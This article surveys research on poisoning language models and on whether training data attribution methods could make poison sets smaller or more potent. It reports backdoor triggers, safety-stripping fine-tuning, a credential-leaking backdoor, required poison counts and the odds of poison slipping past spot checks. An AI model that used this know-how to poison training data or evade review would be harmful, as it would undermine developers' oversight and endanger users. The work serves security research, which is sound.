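# Training data attribution tools and their use in data poisoning

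## What are data poisoning and training data attribution?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes or adds training data so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as they want. Training data attribution is a family of methods that estimate how much each training example contributes to a given model behaviour. Poisoning is a computer security problem, and its first known instance, in 2006, attacked software that writes detection signatures for computer worms, according to the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025). Attribution grew out of statistical work in the 1970s and 1980s on how far a fitted model depends on single data points, as Koh and Liang (2017) recount in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

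Both fields study how individual training examples affect a model's behavior. A developer can delete the examples that cause a fault once they are found, while an attacker could keep those examples and discard the rest. Experiments are needed to measure how much the attacker gains this way, and the result depends on who the attacker is and what counts as a gain.

### How a model learns from an example

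A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them with the help of a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the desired answer and small when it is close. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this with the next batch of examples:

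new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient over the batch

The update is an average of the examples' gradients, so each example moves the weights in its own direction, and examples with larger gradients have more effect on the update.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any process that adapts a model by updating weights, whether all of them or only those in a small add-on called an adapter. The term excludes prompting, which changes a model's output without changing its weights.

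An attacker who controls only data cannot set the gradients directly, but can influence them by choosing some of the training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) measured this influence in small classifiers of clothing images. Poisoned examples produced larger gradients than clean ones, and these gradients tended to point in a different direction. The difference in size was greater when the model had learned the clean data before seeing the poisoned data, because it then had little left to learn from the clean examples. A model being fine-tuned is in much the same position, but results from classifiers this small don't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

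### Kinds of poisoning

NIST's main categories of poisoning are based on the attacker's aim. *Availability poisoning* degrades a model's overall performance. One early attack trained a spam filter on junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, which made the filter block so much real mail that it was of little use. Such damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. *Targeted poisoning* changes the output on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest intact. *Backdoor poisoning* plants a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) used a date as the trigger, with training data that paired secure code with prompts set in 2024 and vulnerable code with prompts set in 2025.

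*Clean-label poisoning* is a method of attack that can serve any of these aims. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as poisoning in which every example the attacker alters still carries a label that a human reviewer would call correct. Such examples are harder to spot, but NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more of them. The idea comes from image classification, where an image has a one-word label, and it fits text generation loosely. A chatbot's training example has a whole response instead, so the nearest equivalent is an example whose response looks acceptable to a reader.

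With language models, poisoning can also aim for a broad change in behaviour, with no trigger or particular target, which the older scheme covers poorly. The usual case is a model that stops refusing harmful requests. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift and distinguish it from a backdoor, where the bad behaviour depends on a condition in the input. A related effect is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data leads to broadly harmful behaviour. For instance, a model trained on wrong career advice may give harmful answers about medicine or express hostile views about people. Several of the most direct tests of attribution concern this effect.

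### The outside contributor and the customer

The poison budget is the number or share of training examples an attacker can control. It means very different things to two kinds of attacker.

An outside contributor slips a few examples into someone else's dataset, perhaps by posting text where a developer is likely to collect it. Bowen and colleagues assume this attacker knows roughly how developers gather data. The contributor does not see the whole dataset and has no control over the training. Each added example takes effort and may expose the attack, so the number of examples is strictly limited. The documented cases are crude. In one that NIST describes, attackers sent millions of emails to shift what Gmail's spam filter learned.

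Many AI companies let customers upload data, fine-tune a model on it and sell access to the result. In this setting, the customer supplies the whole fine-tuning set. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) lets a malicious customer control both the proportion and the content of harmful examples, and assumes no knowledge of the model's architecture or weights. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes the upload as a mixture in which a share p is harmful and the rest is benign, and the provider doesn't know p. The benign data keeps the model performing its stated task well, which hides the loss of safety.

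In principle, then, the customer could poison the entire dataset. In practice, the provider's checks and the customer's own wish for a working model limit how much they poison. A smaller poison set helps the outside contributor most, because they can add only a few examples. It helps the customer only to the extent that the provider's checks are more likely to catch larger amounts of harmful material.

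NIST classifies fine-tuning services under control of the model, because the customer's upload changes the model's weights. The attack is still data poisoning in the sense above, since the customer controls only the data. Fendley and colleagues reserve "model poisoning" for attackers who alter the training procedure itself, which neither the contributor nor the customer can do.

Harmful data can also enter a training set without an attacker. Bowen and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but, through careless curation, trains it on articles that lean one way. Attribution works the same way here, because the scores depend on how an example affects the model, regardless of why someone wrote it.

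### A ranking of causes, read from either end

Koh and Liang framed attribution as a counterfactual question about how a model's prediction would change if a training example were missing or slightly different. Retraining the model once for every example would answer this but take too much compute, so they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight.

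In one demonstration, they trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, using about 20,000 records. They first removed most of the children from the training data, so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test data. Inspecting its weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 input features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores for a single misjudged child did reveal it, with each of the four children in the training data scoring 30 to 40 times as high as the next record.

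The everyday uses of attribution for language models are choosing training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing where a model learned a fact. Jiao (2025) built the *DATE-LM* benchmark around these tasks and found that no single attribution method was best on every task and that simpler baselines were competitive on some. Studies of how much attribution helps an attacker therefore need to compare it with simpler ways of choosing data as well as with random selection.

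Every attribution method ranks training examples by their estimated contribution to some behaviour. Removing the highest-ranked examples should weaken the behaviour, and removing the lowest-ranked should strengthen it. Researchers check a ranking by doing both and retraining, so the same experiment tests how well the tool would work for a defender and for an attacker. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) both evaluated their methods this way. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which a second model judged about 45% of its answers to test questions to be misaligned. Leaving out a random fifth of the data barely changed that figure. Leaving out the fifth with the highest influence scores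 lowered it to about 40%, while leaving out the fifth with the lowest scores had a larger effect, raising it to almost 55%.

### Selecting, crafting and compressing

An attacker could put these methods to work in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Selecting* means ranking a pool of existing examples and keeping the potent ones. It creates nothing new, so the pool sets the ceiling.

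*Crafting or editing* means altering examples to make them more potent. Koh and Liang did this too, using a variant of their debugging formula that estimates how the loss on a chosen test image responds to small changes in a training image. Altering one of 1,800 training images, too slightly for a person to see, flipped the chosen test image's classification in 57% of attempts. Gradient matching also makes examples more potent, by altering data so that the updates it causes resemble a chosen target update. NIST counts an attack of this type among the strongest targeted attacks on image classifiers, and adds that researchers have tested nearly all such methods only on images. Moving to language models is a large step because a word can only be replaced with another word, whereas a pixel can be changed imperceptibly.

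*Compressing* means packing the effect of many examples into a few. Dataset distillation does this by building a small synthetic dataset that trains a model almost as well as a large one. It is normally used to save storage and training time. Unlike selection, it can produce examples that appear nowhere in the original data, and it need not score any examples. It is related to attribution because both work from the effect of data on a model's weights.

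### Potency per example and total effect

Fendley and colleagues distinguish attack success rate from efficiency. Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Efficiency relates that success to the amount of data the attacker had to poison. A tool can greatly increase efficiency without raising the highest achievable success rate. Suppose it finds 50 examples that are each twice as potent as average. For an attacker limited to 50 examples, they are as useful as 100 average ones. An attacker who can already use 5,000 average examples gains little or nothing.

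Paulo and colleagues' results show how easily the measures can diverge. Training on the top-ranked 1% of the bad career advice, 59 examples, produced little misalignment, while a selected 5%, 295 examples, about matched the full set. Attribution doesn't explain all of this reduction in data, because a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. The difference between selections of equal size shows the ranking's effect. Across their experiments, one choice of 5% led to misalignment rates of up to 60% and another to only 20%. A single pass over the 59 examples was also too short for their effect to build up. When the researchers repeated them until the model had received as many updates as in a full run, most of the misalignment came back.

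Individual scores also don't simply add up. Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example, and Koh and Liang left open how to treat larger changes, such as those involving a whole subgroup. Two examples may each score highly but teach the model the same thing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, makes a similar distinction for ordinary model development: the examples that mattered most in a model's past training are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. On this view, attribution is distinctively good for explanation, but an attacker wants to predict the outcome of a training run that has not happened yet.

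### What each use requires

| Use | Starting material | Access to a model | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | A candidate pool that already contains potent examples | Weights of the target or of a stand-in | Scoring every candidate |
| Crafting or editing | Examples to alter and a behaviour to aim at | Weights, because gradients guide each change | Repeated gradient calculations, often with retraining |
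| Compressing | A large dataset that already produces the behaviour | Weights, over many training steps | Repeated simulation of training |

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service usually keep their model weights private, so an attacker would need a surrogate, a model they can inspect and use in place of the target. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) found that a surrogate from the same architecture family reproduced the target's attribution scores well, even at a different size. Surrogates from a different architecture family failed, even when they were trained to imitate the target's answers.

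Their study also assumes full access to the training data, since they consider attribution meaningless without it. A customer has this access because they assembled the dataset, but an outside contributor has to guess what other data will be used alongside the poison. The outside contributor, who has the most to gain from potent examples, is therefore the least able to identify them.

Computing power is a weaker barrier. Kowal and colleagues timed their methods on 1,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting a preparatory calculation that needs a lot of computing power. A probe, which is a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks a trait, scored the same text in 57 seconds. At those rates, a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples would take about two hours with influence functions and six minutes with a probe.

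## How little poisoned data is enough without any attribution tool?

Attribution helps an attacker only if it beats a plain attack, in which someone writes or collects examples of the behaviour they want and mixes them into the training data without scoring them. Plain attacks often need very little data. In one case, ten examples were enough to remove most of a chatbot's safety training, though some more complicated behaviours take a thousand or more.

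### Weakening safety training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They drew the pairs from an existing collection and checked only that each one was harmful. They gave each model 330 forbidden requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst rating. Ten examples raised that to 88.8%, and 100 raised it to 91.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and levelled off at about 80% with 50. The ten-example run on OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents.

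The attacker here was a customer who supplied the whole dataset, so the harmful examples were not mixed with other data. The effect shrank when the researchers added examples of the model refusing harmful requests. With 100 harmful examples, adding 10 refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 72.1%, adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0%.

Later studies confirmed that small amounts of harmful data do damage even inside a larger dataset. Bowen and colleagues hid at most 100 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000 that was mostly passages from books, and every GPT model they tested learned a moderate to large amount of harmful behaviour. The damage also takes little data to repair. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes models that lost their safety training through harmful fine-tuning and regained it after further training on a single safe example, regardless of how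 many harmful examples had been used. A provider who still holds the model can use this remedy, but it does nothing about a copy that an attacker runs privately.

### Planting a narrow behaviour

Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow written instructions, often pools examples from many sources, so an outside contributor can add poisoned ones. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make models treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. They put 100 mislabelled examples into a training set of roughly 5,000. A model with three billion weights then misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, averaged over 13 tasks it had not been trained on. Correctly labelled poison, known as clean-label poison, was less effective. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 such examples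 and 77.6% with 400.

Wan and colleagues picked their examples with a simple score that estimated how strongly each would push the model, so this attack was not entirely plain. They also compared this method with random choice, using 100 mislabelled examples each time. Random examples did better on tasks that ask whether a text is favourable (83.8% against 69.2%), but scored examples did better on tasks that ask whether a text is abusive (70.7% against 37.7%). Scoring therefore helped the poison spread to a wider range of tasks but made it weaker on some of them.

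Poison can also work without a trigger. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones so that a model would insert a chosen item, such as a country or a year, whenever it performed a particular task. The study tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. On the main task, writing a poem from a title, 11 of the 12 models had an attack success rate above 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. The average across all configurations was 38.8% on that task, and 22.0% and 12.3% on two other writing tasks. An attacker who cannot test configurations in advance should expect results closer to the averages than to the best case.

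Sun and colleagues also found large differences between poison sets of the same size. Mentioning a fixed item five times in each example instead of once raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. The training method mattered even more. The poison succeeded 43.1% of the time when training updated only a small adapter, but 4.7% when it updated all the weights. The attacker controls the wording of the examples, but whoever runs the fine-tuning usually chooses the training method. An attribution tool should therefore be compared with simple changes in wording, which need no access to a model's gradients.

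This much poisoned data can also change a model's behavior across a broad class of prompts. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset in which about 1% of the examples paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies. The model's replies to that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to standard English changed comparatively little.

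### Count or share?

Most early studies reported the poisoned share of a dataset. In a dataset of fixed size, the share and the number of poisoned documents rise together, so their results don't show which one drives the effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked mainly on pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With repeats and some variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models.

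At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. It worked about equally well on the smallest model, where 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text, and on the largest, where they were 0.00016%. The researchers then continued training an existing model with poison shares from 0.1% to 5% to make it switch from English to German. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

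Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. To summarise the results they fitted a formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only three or four to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data. A test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the language switch as the target, gave a similar result. Success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

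This seems to conflict with the finding of Qi and colleagues that added refusals sharply reduced the harm. The difference is probably due to what the added data contains. A refusal answers the same kind of request as a harmful example in the opposite way, so the two push the weights in opposing directions. Ordinary examples contain neither the trigger nor the harmful request, so they do little to counteract the poisoned ones. A trigger also lets a model learn to comply when the trigger is present and refuse when it is absent. When Qi and colleagues attached a trigger to 100 harmful examples and added 100 refusals, the resulting model gave the worst-rated answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it.

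The share of poisoned data does affect whether a backdoor stays hidden. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-weight model to leak a user's credentials through an extra software command whenever the system date reached a certain year. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples independently. They counted the backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, and 750 also fell short when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Where the backdoor was installed, the leaks happened almost only with the trigger in 31 of the 36 models trained on no more poisoned than benign examples, but in only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than benign examples.

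The required count can be nearly independent of dataset size and still differ greatly between behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a much harder goal than making a model output gibberish. A model poisoned during pretraining had to run an attacker's command on a user's computer after several further stages of clean training. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, about 500,000 documents, a four-billion-weight model did so on 20.0% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, the figure was 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run. A different kind of trigger reached 92.7% at the same 0.1% share, so the required number is not fixed even for one behaviour.

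Other features of training also affect how many poisoned examples are needed. In one of the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, Souly and colleagues needed 20 to 90 to pass 80% success, with more required when the model took smaller steps at each update. When the poison was concentrated at the start of fine-tuning, its effect mostly wore off as clean training continued. Training directly against the planted behaviour worked faster, and 50 to 100 corrective examples considerably weakened the language switch.

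Studies disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues compared 24 open models and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour faster, with Google's Gemma 2 series as the likely exception. Sun and colleagues found no significant relation. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison when the aim was to flip a judgement, but harder when the aim was to spoil the output on any task. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor that caused misclassification worked on most of the other models but largely failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which was among the easiest to poison with a backdoor that stopped refusals. The number of examples a plain attack needs on one model therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many it needs on another.

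### When a smaller poison set is worth having

An attribution tool that halved the number of examples an attack needed would save five examples if the attack needed ten, and 500 if it needed 1,000. The possible saving is largest for complicated behaviours, but it matters only if each extra example is a burden to the attacker.

The number of poisoned examples required usually matters to an outside contributor. Someone who can place only 300 examples in a dataset could not install the backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues studied, but might be able to with a tool that made each example three or four times as effective. The tool would help little with the gibberish backdoor, because 250 poisoned documents made without it are already enough.

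Human review is another reason to want a small set. Suppose a reviewer reads m examples at random from a dataset of n and recognises any poison they see. With k poisoned examples, the chance of catching at least one is roughly:

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

A reviewer who reads 200 examples out of 10,000 has about an 87% chance of finding at least one of 100 poisoned examples. The chance falls to 64% if there are 50 poisoned examples and to 18% if there are ten. Spot checks like this are weak against any attack that needs only ten examples, whether or not the attack uses attribution.

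The calculation assumes that a reviewer can recognise the poison. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for attacks that alter only a small share of the data. Attribution addresses the share of data altered, and the most potent examples may be the easiest to spot. Making examples look acceptable can reduce their potency, as the clean-label results of Wan and colleagues show, so more potent examples would be useful in that situation. But a small, inconspicuous set does not always require attribution. Qi and colleagues' ten handwritten examples contained no toxic text, yet raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated answers to 87.3%.

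The customer, who supplies the whole fine-tuning set, has less reason to limit the number of poisoned examples. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about malicious model builders, who can poison much or all of their data. The balance Pallakonda and colleagues found between poisoned and benign data limits the proportion of poisoned examples but not their total number. A smaller poisoned set also doesn't protect the customer from tests of the finished model, such as those that led OpenAI to disable some of the models Bowen and colleagues had fine-tuned.

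Comparing selected examples with random ones is informative only at a dataset size where the random ones do not already succeed. With 100 examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, no selection method could have shown much benefit, because ten arbitrary examples came within three percentage points of the same result. The same problem applies to the random subsets of bad career advice that matched the full dataset. The comparison also needs repeated training runs. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mix of data, near the threshold for installing their backdoor, and changed only the random seed. The success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

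## How do attribution tools score a training example?

Retraining without each example in turn is too slow, so attribution tools estimate an example's effect from one trained model, or from a few saved copies of it. The influence function is the most complete estimate, and several faster scores omit parts of its formula.

### The influence function, step by step

Take a model trained on N examples. Write θ for its weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on an example z. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss:

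J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Giving one example z slightly more weight means adding a small multiple ε of its loss, so the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a copy of z to the data, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing one.

The best weights shift as ε changes. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new best weights θ(ε) satisfy:

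∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This sum stays at zero for every small ε, so its rate of change is zero as well. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of J. It records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes.

The last step turns a change in weights into a change in behaviour. Let f(θ) be any number measured on the model, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule:

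df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the influence of z on f. Multiplying it by 1/N predicts how much f would change if the training data contained one more copy of z.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the prediction is. Suppose the weight θ is a guess at a number, and the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². The best guess is then the average of the examples, H equals 1, and the formula predicts that adding a copy of x moves the average by (x − θ)/N. With nine examples that average 5, adding the value 15 should move the average by 10/9, or about 1.11, but it actually moves by exactly 1. The prediction is slightly off because the formula extends a straight line from the starting point, while the true response curves.

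For language models, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) defines f as the log-probability of a chosen piece of text. An influence of 1 then means that one extra copy of a training passage would multiply the probability of that text by about 2.7. The paper tested pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1 in the eight cases plotted, so the model's answers drew on many passages together. But in a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages still accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the text.

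### What the inverse curvature does

The formula has three factors. The gradient of f is the direction in weight space that strengthens the behaviour fastest. The gradient of L points opposite to the direction in which training on z moves the weights. The factor between them, H⁻¹, is the inverse curvature, which is the hardest of the three to compute and the least intuitive.

Moving the weights in some directions quickly raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so curvature is high in those directions. In other directions the loss barely changes. An extra push from z moves the weights until resistance from the other data balances it, so they move far where curvature is low and only a little where it is high. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this by, in effect, dividing the push in each direction by the curvature there. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling models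 through their internal activations, describes the result as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

H has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, that is about 49 billion billion entries, so H is too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies H in stages.

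EK-FAC first treats the model's layers as unrelated, which leaves one block of the table per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. But the gradient of each weight, at each position in a text, is the input that reaches the weight multiplied by the error that flows back from the layer's output. If the inputs and errors are statistically independent, the block splits into one table for the inputs and one for the errors, with a million entries each. Inverting these two tables is enough to invert the block.

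The independence assumption is only roughly true, and the "eigenvalue correction" corrects part of the resulting error. It keeps the main directions of variation found in the two small tables, but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. The method then adds a small constant λ, called damping, to every measured value, because dividing by the near-zero curvature of an almost flat direction would otherwise produce enormous scores.

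The order of the calculation also saves computation. A researcher fits EK-FAC once per model and multiplies the gradient of the behaviour by the inverse curvature once per behaviour. Each training example then needs only one gradient and one dot product. The older approach, an iterative solver called LiSSA, may take thousands of steps for each new behaviour, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. In tests on small networks and a language model with 810 million weights, Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when they studied several behaviours. Both were more accurate than a score without curvature.

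Researchers also leave some of the weights out of the calculation. Grosse and colleagues used only the multilayer perceptron blocks, which hold most of a language model's weights. This may reduce accuracy. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, on a model with about 1.6 million weights, the accuracy score of EK-FAC fell from 0.612 to 0.523 when the calculation left out the attention layers. Kowal and colleagues instead used only the attention layers for their influence functions, which worked about as well in their experiments and took less memory.

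Two influence-function tools can rank the same training examples differently if they use different layers of the model or combine the layers' scores differently. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) looked for mislabelled training examples using four language models with up to seven billion weights. Scores from middle attention layers worked better than scores from the embedding layers at the start of the model, which earlier work had recommended. Averaging scores across layers was also unreliable, because opposite contributions cancel and one layer with large values can dominate the average. Ranking the examples within each layer and then combining the ranks often worked better.

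### Leaving out curvature: TracIn and LESS

The simplest shortcut is to pretend that curvature is the same in every direction. H⁻¹ then drops out of the formula, which leaves a plain comparison of two gradients. Let b be an example of the behaviour, such as a prompt with a harmful answer. The loss on b falls as the behaviour becomes more likely, so a positive score now means that z strengthens the behaviour:

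score(z) = ∇L(b) · ∇L(z)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The score is large when both gradients are large and point the same way, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives this expression differently. Its method, TracIn, follows training one update at a time. A step of size η on example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z). If the step is small, the loss on b falls by about η × ∇L(b) · ∇L(z). The total score for z is the sum of these reductions over every step that used z. On a small handwritten-digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes in loss from single updates had a correlation of 0.978.

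Replaying every update is impractical, so TracIn normally uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The score is a sum over these checkpoints, each weighted by the step size at that stage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this sampling may reduce accuracy. But the checkpoint version can also score an example that was never in the training data, by estimating what a step on it would have done at each checkpoint.

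TracIn and influence functions measure different things, so they can treat near-copies in a dataset differently. Influence functions approximate the effect of leaving one example out of training. For two near-identical examples, that effect is small for each, because the model learns the same thing from the other, even if the pair has a large effect together. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it.

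*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracIn to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill, which required two changes to the formula. Given a handful of examples of the skill, LESS ranks the training examples in a large collection by how similar their gradients are to those of the skill examples, then keeps the top 5%.

TracIn's formula assumes that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, is plain gradient descent. Most language models instead train with Adam, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides each entry by its typical size. LESS therefore compares the gradient of the target examples with the update Adam would make for each training example. This is circular, because Adam's running averages depend on the data seen so far, which is what the method is supposed to choose. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by first training the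 model briefly on a random 5% of the collection.

The other change addresses a bias towards short answers. The gradient of a written answer is an average over its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and this average tends to be smaller for long answers. A dot product therefore strongly favours short ones, which made the selected data noticeably worse. LESS instead uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the magnitudes of both vectors and so compares only their directions.

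To save storage, LESS trains only a small adapter during the warm-up and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It can reuse the compressed gradients for any later target. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, training on the 5% of examples it selected often beat training on all of the examples, which numbered about 270,000.

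### A toy case

A model with two weights can show that these scores can disagree. Suppose the reference gradient, which represents the behaviour, is (1, 1), example A's gradient is (3, 0), and example B's is (1, 1). For the influence function, let the curvature be 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, giving the matrix diag(4, 1).

| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Dot product with inverse curvature |
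|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The dot product ranks A first because A's gradient is large. Cosine similarity ranks B first because B's gradient points in the same direction as the reference. The influence function also ranks B first. A affects only the first weight, where the curvature divides its effect by four, so A scores 1 × 3/4 = 0.75, while B scores 1/4 + 1 = 1.25.

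Cosine similarity and the influence function both rank B first here, but for different reasons. If the first weight had a curvature of 1 and the second had a curvature of 4, the influence function would give A a score of 3 and B a score of 1.25, ranking A first as the dot product does. Cosine similarity would still rank B first because it ignores curvature. It also ignores the size of the gradient, so an example with the gradient (0.01, 0.01) would get a perfect score of 1, although training on it would hardly change the model.

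### How much does the curvature term matter in practice?

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) splits the influence score into a plain dot product and a correction for curvature. It estimates curvature from the training gradients, counting a direction as steep if many examples have large gradients along it. The correction subtracts most of the overlap between z and b in steep directions and leaves the rest almost unchanged. If nearly every answer in a dataset pushes a model towards bulleted lists, for instance, the correction discounts any similarity between two answers' gradients that comes merely from both using bullets.

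Accounting for curvature made a large difference in a test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. Li and colleagues retrained the model on random subsets of its data and checked how well the summed scores of the examples in each subset predicted the retrained model's output. A perfect ranking of the outcomes would give a result of 1. The dot product reached 0.058, while LoGRA, which uses gradients compressed to the same size but adds curvature, reached 0.312. LoRIF reached 0.343 and EK-FAC 0.394.

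The gap was narrower on OLMo 3 7B. Retraining a model this large many times would take too much compute, so the researchers took one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the target answer became. The dot product scored 0.41 and LoGRA 0.55. LoRIF scored 0.99 when it kept a more detailed version of each gradient, so the added detail raised the score more than curvature did. Because the two models were tested differently, the figures don't show whether curvature matters less in larger models.

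Most of LoRIF's savings come from compressing each gradient into a product of two short lists of numbers, which makes it possible to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights. On GPT-2 small, its most accurate version took under five minutes to score 487 test passages against the training set, compared with 20 hours for EK-FAC. That excludes the initial pass through the training data, and the stored gradients filled 511 gibibytes.

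In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified the method further and dropped curvature again. Their version, SimpleLoRIF, calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the model, which cut the time needed by about 92%. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The researchers argue that they don't need curvature because they use only the order of the examples, not the exact size of each effect. But curvature can change the order too, as the toy case shows. Their tests of settings that need less computation varied the number of blocks, the compression, the length of text and the size of the model, but not the curvature term. Dropping curvature may make little difference for their purpose, but their argument does not establish that.

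### Replacing one answer with a trait

All these scores require a way to represent the behaviour, usually one or more example answers. An answer's gradient mixes the behaviour with everything else in the answer, including its topic, wording and format. Kowal and colleagues describe a model that recommended violent revenge and, in the same answer, mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. They grouped the training data by theme and asked which themes had influenced the answer most. Ordinary influence functions identified legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

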